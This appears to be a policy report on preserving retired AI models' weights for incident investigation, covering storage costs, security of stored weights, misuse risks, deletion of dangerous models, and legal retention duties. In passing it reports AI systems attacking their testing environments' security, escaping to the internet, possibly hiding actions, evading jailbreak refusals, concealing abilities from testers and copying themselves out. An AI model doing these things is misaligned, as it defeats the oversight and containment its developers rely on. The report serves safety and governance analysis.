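| Keeps each one always ready | $502 million |

No company would keep 600 old versions ready to run at all times, and testing each one would be wasteful because updates to the same model usually share a program and differ only in their weights. If the 600 versions belonged to 30 families, the developer could test one version from each family for about $420,000 a year and check the other files for damage at about $8 each. When an update is a small add-on to unchanged weights, the developer needs to save only the add-on.

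It would therefore be reasonable to keep every version in cheap storage and spend engineers' time on only one version per family. Keeping only major releases would save little on storage and would discard short-lived faulty versions like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Who could pay

The developer is the obvious party to pay for storage and yearly tests, since it earned money from the model and already has the engineers. At $14,000 a year, ten years of upkeep would cost about $140,000. A regulator could require the developer to set that sum aside when it releases a large model, so that the money would still be there if the company failed.

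Fees from researchers can cover the chip time for ordinary use. In a calculation Antra quotes from Claude Sonnet 4, a large experiment would bring in $4,800 at normal prices and use $455 of computing, before counting idle capacity. Antra also proposes an independent non-profit foundation that would hold the weights without publishing them and run a system built for research. Donors or several developers could then share the cost of engineers who know how to keep old models working, which would be cheaper than each company keeping its own small team.

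For an incident investigation, a court or regulator could order the developer to supply the chip time, or could pay for it from a common fund. A day of chip time, at $2,300, would probably cost less than the investigator's time.

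## Security and misuse risks of keeping old models

The cost estimates for keeping a model leave out the expense of guarding it. A withdrawn model can still do harm if someone steals the stored weights or misuses the model when the developer runs it again for an investigation.

A company can recover from misuse much more easily than from theft. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which the contractors could access for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took the weights. If somebody had, Anthropic could have closed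 the accounts but could not have recalled the model.

### Protecting stored weights

A thief who has a model's weights can avoid the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in a report on protecting weights (2024) that running a stolen model takes only computing power and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations. A rerun needs the original code as well as the weights, and the code reveals the architecture, so a thief who took both from an archive would need only computing power. A developer could keep the two in separate places under separate keys and bring them together only for an approved rerun.

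Extra copies protect against accidental loss, but as RAND warns, good security around one copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of accidental loss every year. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the copies are independent and nobody replaces a lost one. Over ten years, the chance that somebody steals at least one of *n* copies is 1 − 0.999^(10*n*), and the chance of losing all of them is (1 − 0.99^10)^*n*.

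| Copies | Chance of a theft in ten years | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.09% |

A third copy of a retired model adds as much risk of theft as the second, but it reduces the risk of losing the model by much less. Three copies make sense for an old chatbot, while two might be better for a model that could do serious damage.

Each person who can read the weights adds risk, because that person could steal them or an attacker could take over their account. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit access to a few tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Limiting access should be easier with a retired model, because nobody has to improve it or serve it to customers.

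Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, so the developer has to protect the key. One method is to split it into five shares and give them to different people, including some outside the company. Any three shares can rebuild the key, but any two reveal nothing about it. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of betraying the archive, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. Splitting the key also protects against accidents. If each share has a 10% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.9%.

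A split key doesn't protect the model during a rerun, because the chips need the weights decrypted. Confidential computing, a hardware method that keeps data encrypted except inside the processor, would reduce this risk. RAND's experts strongly supported it, but it was not ready for full-scale use in mid-2024. Restarting an old model every year to check that it still runs would also expose the weights, so a developer might prefer to test a less dangerous model from the same family.

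Offline storage removes any route to the weights over the internet. RAND assumed that developers usually have to keep leading models online, which limits how far they can isolate those models. A retired model has no customers, so its developer can disconnect it completely.

During reruns, the hardware can also limit how much data leaves the machine. A hundred replies of 600 tokens take up about 240 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte an hour, sending out the replies would take 15 minutes and sending out the weights would take more than 200 years. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would badly disrupt legitimate work. The disruption is less of a problem for an investigator who needs only text, but a study of the model's activations would need a higher limit.

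### RAND's levels and what developers say they meet

The 2024 report defines five security levels, from SL1, which stops only amateurs, to SL5. The table describes the top three.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Fewer people with access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four layers |
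| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for it.

Developers do not publicly state which of these levels they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Their disclosures are also hard to compare. Anthropic uses its own standard, ASL-3, and says that a May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers the standard covers. That exclusion matters for an archive, where a few trusted people may hold the keys to models that hardly anyone else checks on. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also counts weight security among the company's defences against misbehaving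 models, but this doesn't translate into a RAND level either.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company approaches severe risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's measures include encrypting weights in storage and in transit and requiring several people to approve certain actions. The framework also refers to general standards such as ISO 27001, which cover how an organisation manages security but do not certify that it could stop a particular attacker.

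OpenAI required its highest level of security for all work with Astra models, including GPT-6 Astra, and kept much of that work on hold until the systems met the new standard, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The restrictions include encrypting checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI will have to keep these protections in place after it retires GPT-6 Astra, because the weights will be no safer in storage.

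### Why an old model can be easier to misuse

Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, because training teaches it to refuse certain requests. A snapshot from 2026 will be no better at refusing in 2030, but people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports jailbreak tests about hacking in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier, refused 59%. The older model failed to refuse nearly five times as often.

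Other safeguards need staff to maintain them, such as the real-time filters, monitoring of conversations afterward, rewards for people who report flaws, and rapid response to new attacks that Anthropic lists in its February 2026 risk report. A developer has little reason to continue this work for a model that no customer uses. If it later brings the model back for a researcher, the filters may be years out of date.

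The developer could put its current filters around the old model without changing the weights. Anthropic already offers one set of weights with two levels of protection. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users.

However, a new filter could block the reply an investigator is studying. The developer can avoid this by having the filter record what it would have blocked but let it through, as OpenAI did in one test of Astra. In the medication case, the filter could flag every reply that encouraged the woman to stop her tablets, and the investigator would still receive all hundred replies. If the replies might contain instructions for a weapon, the developer could withhold the flagged text and release only the number of flagged replies.

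### What a misuser would gain

Keeping an old model adds risk only to the extent that criminals can do more with it than with the alternatives. For Claude 3 Haiku, the added risk is close to zero because many newer models are more capable, and anyone can download some of them and run them without the developer's filters or monitoring.

The comparison is less certain for recent models. According to a post on ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, whose weights are freely available, is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, restricting Mythos 5 prevents less harm than it seems to. But the post states only as an opinion that the two are equally capable, which is weak evidence for relaxing controls on a model that has attacked real people's software.

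Models weaker than the best available are still useful for serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class, and it concerned distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, so they are not a representative sample, and its restrictions on the Mythos models may have kept criminals away. Even so, the cases show that an old model still needs some supervision when its rivals are more dangerous.

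### When retired models become more dangerous

When Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve its models, the ones it was about to retire dated from 2024 and early 2025. Later retirements will include much more dangerous models. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In one test, while working on known flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported.

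If Astra stays in service for 16 months, as GPT-5 will have done, OpenAI will retire it around the beginning of 2028. The stored copy will probably become less dangerous over time, because software companies will fix many of the flaws it could find and comparable models may become available for download. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a temporary period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. But companies may still be fixing those flaws when OpenAI retires Astra. Knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon would stay dangerous for longer, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed with a software update.

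A dangerous model should keep the same protection after retirement, and its developer should relax it only after checking what attackers can do without the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies similar reasoning to models still in development. It requires safeguards for a Critical model "irrespective of deployment plans", because such a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

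An old model may also behave worse than its successor during a rerun. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Anyone who reruns Sol with tools after its retirement should be prepared for such attacks.

A preserved model's isolation should not depend on software settings alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in its July incidents reached the internet because another organisation had misconfigured a test environment. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, so nothing else stopped them. If a preserved model runs on a machine with no network connection, a wrong setting cannot put it online.

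### Whether to destroy the most dangerous models

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights. He points out that a capable model may hide its abilities from testers, and that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release in 2023. A company could therefore learn only after release that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself.

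A company that had promised to keep every model would still have to shut a dangerous one down quickly. Häggström argues that if the danger were severe enough, even keeping the weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. The company should then break its promise. He thinks this situation is plausible, and if it is, the company should not have made the promise.

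Some events in 2026 support his concern about late discoveries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not discover a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) expresses doubt that Anthropic can reliably prevent future models from copying themselves out of its systems. But developers recognised the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Astra before release, so testing can still give a useful warning.

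Offline storage answers much of the objection. A reader who replied to Häggström suggested keeping the dangerous model in a disconnected, heavily guarded facility, letting safety researchers study it for a time, and then deleting it. A model stored offline cannot copy itself because it is not running, and another AI cannot reach it over a network. People with access could still steal it, but the deletion date limits how long they have. At the invented theft rate used earlier, one copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in ten years and a 0.2% chance in two.

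Whether 0.2% is acceptable depends on the possible harm. It might be acceptable for a model that could help criminals break into companies, but not for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

If every copy of a model is encrypted, the developer can delete them all by destroying the key. This includes copies that staff have forgotten, like the checkpoint that OpenAI initially missed after the Hugging Face break-in. The method works only if nobody has a spare key. RAND's SL5 rules forbid spare keys, which makes deletion reliable but also means that an accident with the key could destroy the evidence.

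Anthropic could also add an explicit exception to its promise for models that are too dangerous to keep, so that it would not have to choose between keeping its word and protecting the public. However, a company facing a lawsuit over an incident would have an obvious reason to decide that the model responsible was too dangerous to keep. The exception should therefore require an independent body to agree and allow time for reruns before deletion, subject to any legal duty to keep or delete the model. In an emergency, the company could lock the model immediately and decide later whether to delete it.

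Deleting the weights and keeping only records would protect the public better than storing the weights in any vault. Before deletion, the developer could run thousands of tests and save the replies, token probabilities and activations. But investigators could not test an explanation they thought of later, as is also true of a preservation package. If Anthropic had deleted the early version of Opus 4.6 in the spring, it would have done so before its staff knew there was an incident to test.

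Investigators most need the models behind the worst incidents, but the case for destroying those models is also the strongest. One example is the research model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI encrypted and locked it, which was better than deleting it at once because the company can still delete it later. Häggström's argument for deletion is convincing when even a very small chance of theft would be intolerable, but showing that would take strong evidence about the model's abilities.

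### Matching the controls to the model

Developers already offer different levels of access to models in service. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work before expanding access, and it makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A similar scheme could work for retired models. The table shows one possible version, with examples of how a developer might treat current models after retirement.

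| Model | Who may run it | Where it runs | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than models anyone can download, such as Claude 3 Haiku | Anyone who proves their identity | An ordinary API | Automatic logs and filters |
| Rated High for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Named researchers with an approved plan | Isolated servers without internet access | Full logs and live monitoring |
| Rated Critical, such as GPT-6 Astra | A few vetted researchers | A disconnected machine at a secure site | Two people present, a split key, and a review of all text before it leaves |

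An identity check should establish who the applicant is and whether they have a history of misuse. For the two stricter groups, a reviewer also has to read the plan and check that the tests fit the incident.

Logs should record who ran the model, the inputs and settings they used, and what the model wrote. These records help the developer find misuse and let investigators prove what they did. But someone has to review them promptly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only a week after it happened. Most reruns would still be affordable with live monitoring, since OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. At that rate, a day of chip time at $2,300 would cost about $460 more.

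A model's original rating can become outdated too. If people have found new ways to use a model since its release, the developer should test it again before deciding which controls apply.

The controls should also depend on what the investigator wants to do. If Astra had given the advice in the medication case, the investigator would need to run only one fixed conversation, without tools. A reviewer could read the conversation beforehand, and the hundred replies would not help anyone break into a computer. The developer could run this test itself on a disconnected machine and send the investigator the replies, even though the model is rated Critical. An investigator who wanted to know why Astra had attacked a server would have to let it use tools and write working attacks, which would justify the strictest controls in the table.

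## What the law requires developers to keep after an incident

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York require companies to keep documents and, for some systems, logs. None expressly requires a company to keep an old model in runnable form. An investigator who wants to rerun an incident has to rely on a regulator acting before the weights are gone, or on the much older duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

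### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's strictest record-keeping rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications. Others are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties in the table fall on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

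| Rule | What the provider must do | Must the model still run? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 | Keep specified documents for ten years after the system goes on the market | No | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 19 | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | No | The same dates |
| Article 73(6) | Tell the authorities before altering the system in an investigation, if that could affect a later evaluation of the causes | Not expressly | August 2, 2026, but with little effect before the dates above |

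The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the Omnibus kept Article 73's starting date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 covers hardly any systems until those rules apply. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company's hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from all three articles for years.

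The documents listed in Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* would give an investigator a good description of the system. They include the technical documentation, the records of the provider's quality controls, any decisions by outside inspectors and the declaration that the system meets EU rules. Providers must keep them for ten years, more than seven times as long as the typical retired model in Siddiqui's sample was in service. Each country must arrange for the documents to stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. But as Ku and Siddiqui point out, neither Article 18 nor Article 19 requires the exact version, its weights or the service that ran it to stay usable.

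Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the Act's minimum retention period for logs as six months, which other laws, particularly on data protection, can change. In the medication case, the complaint took six months to reach an investigator, so the logs could be deleted just as the investigation started. The Act also requires the logs to record events that help identify risks, but these records might not include the full conversation or the app's hidden instructions.

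Article 73(6) comes closest to protecting the model itself. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it promptly. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It doesn't need their permission, however, and the article sets no period for keeping the original system.

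The EU's medical device law has an almost identical sentence about altering a device "or a sample of the batch concerned". That makes sense for a pacemaker, which an engineer may have to cut open to examine. An AI provider could easily keep the original snapshot and experiment on a copy. The rule is harder to apply when a provider deletes the model in a routine retirement. Deletion alters the model about as completely as possible, but the provider could argue that a retirement is not an investigation. The Commission's guidance could settle this. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that the draft repeats the ban on altering a system without informing the authorities. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

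These articles would probably not help the woman in the medication case, because an ordinary chat app is not on the high-risk list. The app might be high-risk if the company had sold it as a medical device, but Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The harm to her health would therefore come under the medical device rules.

### General-purpose models

A different chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must track, document and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them starting a year later.

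The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies when developers should report incidents and how long they should keep the documentation. Signing is voluntary, and a developer may show that it complies with the law in some other way. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final version within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

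The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs and whatever else contributed. In the medication case, a developer that had signed the code could copy the ninth reply into its report within minutes, but it would need a rerun to establish whether the complaint about the doctor had contributed to the advice. The developer therefore has a good reason to keep the snapshot until it has filed the final report, but the code doesn't require it to. It only has to report what it knows and record what is missing.

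The code covers some of the information that Anthropic's preservation promise leaves out. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that describes the available versions and includes the system prompt. For ten years after release, the signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safety measures and, as far as the signatory knows, how the model fits into larger systems. An engineer could use these to rebuild part of the serving system if someone had kept the weights.

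The code could encourage developers to delete the weights of dangerous old models, because signatories must protect a model from theft until they publish its weights or the weights are "securely deleted". The incentive is weaker for ordinary old models, which the code exempts from this duty if they are less capable than a model that people can already download.

The Commission can demand access to a model that still exists. A regulation on evaluating general-purpose models entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the Commission can request access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and can set minimum speeds for the service. These powers would be enough for a thorough rerun.

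The Omnibus also lets the AI Office order a company to keep "all data and documents" needed to check whether it has followed the Act. This power applies when the same company makes both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It probably wouldn't cover the medication app, because the app's maker bought access to another company's model.

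Weights are data in the ordinary sense, so an order could reasonably cover them, but the Omnibus does not mention them. The Office should name the snapshot in the order to avoid a dispute. It should also issue the order quickly. The Office has five years to act on an infringement, and if a company deleted the model after one year, the Office could still impose a fine during the remaining four but could not run the model. Even a successful rerun might not directly benefit a victim, because the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act.

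### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that these laws and Illinois's SB 315 define such incidents identically, and that a report needs little more than a date and a brief summary. A developer could delete the model the same day it files the report without breaking the reporting rules.

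SB 53's retention duty applies to documents, not models. A developer that removes sensitive passages from a safety document before publishing it must keep what it removed for five years.

Many incidents would not trigger a report. Three of the four reportable categories require actual harm, and one of those requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. It involved no physical injury and limited financial loss, and nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

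They argue that reporting should begin before such facts are settled, since the purpose of a report is to establish them, and that agencies need powers to investigate afterwards. They list several unanswered questions, including whether strong pressure in the task produced the behaviour or the behaviour emerged more naturally. OpenAI could answer part of this from the prompts. Measuring how much the pressure mattered would require rerunning the model with and without it, so an agency investigating the incident would also need the power to stop the company from deleting the model.

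Congress is considering three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Evaluating a model before release produces useful results for comparison, but it doesn't keep the model available for an investigation two years later. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability could lead to more lawsuits in which the model is evidence, but it also gives a company a reason to delete an old model before anybody complains. Any bill that creates liability should therefore specify how long the developer has to keep each snapshot.

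### The duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit

American courts already require companies to preserve relevant evidence once they are in a lawsuit or can reasonably expect one. A company usually meets this duty with a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to suspend routine deletion. The duty isn't specific to AI, but there is no obvious reason it would exclude model weights. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also let one side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic information, and California has a similar rule. A request to run a snapshot a hundred times fits that wording well.

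Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a company loses electronic information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the information before telling the jury to presume it was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the company.

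AISI's comparison of Mythos 5 with its successors would be strong evidence against a developer that deleted a snapshot and claimed its newest model was an adequate replacement.

The main weakness of the duty is that it starts late. In the medication case, the conversation took place in May, the developer retired the snapshot in October, and the complaint reached the investigator in November. If the developer had deleted the weights in October, it would probably have broken no rule, since it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. The woman might also sue only the app company, in which case the developer would generally have no duty to preserve evidence until it received a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. Her lawyer should therefore write to both companies, name the snapshot and ask them to keep everything.

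*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, shows why the exact version of a model matters. The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide argue that the design of GPT-4o was defective. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The claim about the model's design makes the model relevant evidence, so OpenAI should be keeping the versions that ChatGPT ran during the boy's months of conversations, including the March 2025 update. He died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so a legal hold that covered only that update would miss the versions he used. A court order or an agreement between the parties should list those versions by date, because an order to preserve "GPT-4o" or "chat logs" could leave some out.

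### The New York Times order

The best-known preservation order against an AI company covered only logs. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that evidence was disappearing when users deleted their chats, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and much of the API, but not ChatGPT's business and education versions for large organisations.

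OpenAI objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of people who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts that the news publishers had identified.

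For about four and a half months, an order in a copyright dispute preserved evidence that could be useful for unrelated incidents. If a user received dangerous flattery from GPT-4o on April 27, 2025, and deleted the chat that night, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased it by May 27, so the order probably came in time to save it. But the order did not give that user a right to see the log, and it did not preserve the version of GPT-4o that wrote the reply.

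The same case produced a dispute about running the models. In November 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had offered the Times's experts $15,000 worth of queries and proposed sharing the cost of any more, while the Times expected to need about $800,000 worth. So parties can negotiate access to models as well as logs, but few injured individuals could pay what a large newspaper can. The woman in the medication case would need far fewer queries, but a court should still decide who pays before the developer charges for them.

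### When the developer fails

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court still has to approve the sale. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will continue and the buyer will receive users' accounts and data, except those of people under 18.

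Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. Keeping children's conversations from a buyer is a sensible protection, but it could make incidents harder to investigate. Rerunning an incident requires both the model and the conversations, and the buyer might hold the model while the old company held the conversations that the lawsuits are about. If someone then erased the children's data to protect their privacy, the model alone would be of little use.

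A bankrupt company can sell its model weights to pay its debts. Current models may fetch a good price, but a retired snapshot earns nothing and costs money to guard. American bankruptcy law lets the person running the estate, after notifying creditors, abandon property that is a burden or has little value. A buyer may also decline old versions, since it is paying for a service that works today.

People with claims against the company should therefore ask the bankruptcy court to decide what happens to the models before it approves a sale. The court could require the buyer to keep every snapshot named in a pending lawsuit, along with the code that runs it, and to allow reruns. If the buyer refused, the estate could deposit a copy with an archive and set aside money for its upkeep.

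### Duties to delete

Other laws require companies to delete data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. It makes an exception for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim, so the app company could keep the woman's conversation for her case even after it would otherwise have had to delete the text. The exception doesn't justify keeping everybody's conversations forever in case somebody sues.

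Erasure is much harder when personal data has influenced the weights. A developer cannot find and delete one person's data in a model the way it could delete a row in a table. Training the model to stop repeating the data produces a new snapshot, which may also behave differently when the incident is rerun. The developer could serve the new snapshot to customers and restrict the original to investigators, but the original would still contain the data. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said those regulators can order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

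American regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. In 2022, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders are meant to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times has asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. The lawsuit led OpenAI to preserve billions of words of chat, but it could also result in the loss of the models that generated them.

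These duties conflict when a model built on unlawful data has also injured somebody. If a regulator orders the model destroyed immediately, the injured person loses the chance of a rerun because of a separate wrong to other people. The regulator could instead order the company to stop using the model at once and give a sealed copy to a custodian until the pending cases end. The company would no longer profit from the data, which is most of what a destruction order is meant to achieve. But if the model can repeat private medical records or produce images of real children, even a sealed copy keeps those people at risk, and a judge might reasonably allow only a few weeks for reruns.

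### What happens after an air accident

After an aircraft accident in the United States, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them or releases them. Before then, people may move the wreckage only to rescue somebody, protect it from further damage or protect the public. The operator must also keep its internal reports and memos about the accident.

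Even this system loses evidence if nobody acts in time. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off soon enough after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress has since required many airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours. A chat service that deletes its logs after 30 days can lose evidence in the same way if nobody saves them before then.

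In some ways, a similar duty would be easier for AI developers to meet. An airline may lose the use of a damaged aircraft for months, whereas a developer can copy a snapshot in an afternoon, store it cheaply and keep serving customers. But unlike wreckage, a preserved model can repeat what it did in the incident, so an agency that took custody of one would need much better security than a guarded hangar provides.

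The NTSB's separation from the courts would also be hard to copy. The agency investigates to prevent further accidents, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. People can therefore cooperate with less fear that its conclusions will be used against them in those suits. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can fine the company it is investigating, so the company has good reason to volunteer as little information as possible.

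The main difference is that people know right away when an aircraft has crashed, so the duty to preserve the wreckage has an obvious starting point. In the medication case, it took months for anyone to connect the woman's illness with the chatbot. A duty that began with an incident report would have started after the developer had retired the model. An equivalent rule for AI would have to apply to every snapshot when the developer withdraws it, before anyone knows whether it was involved in an incident.
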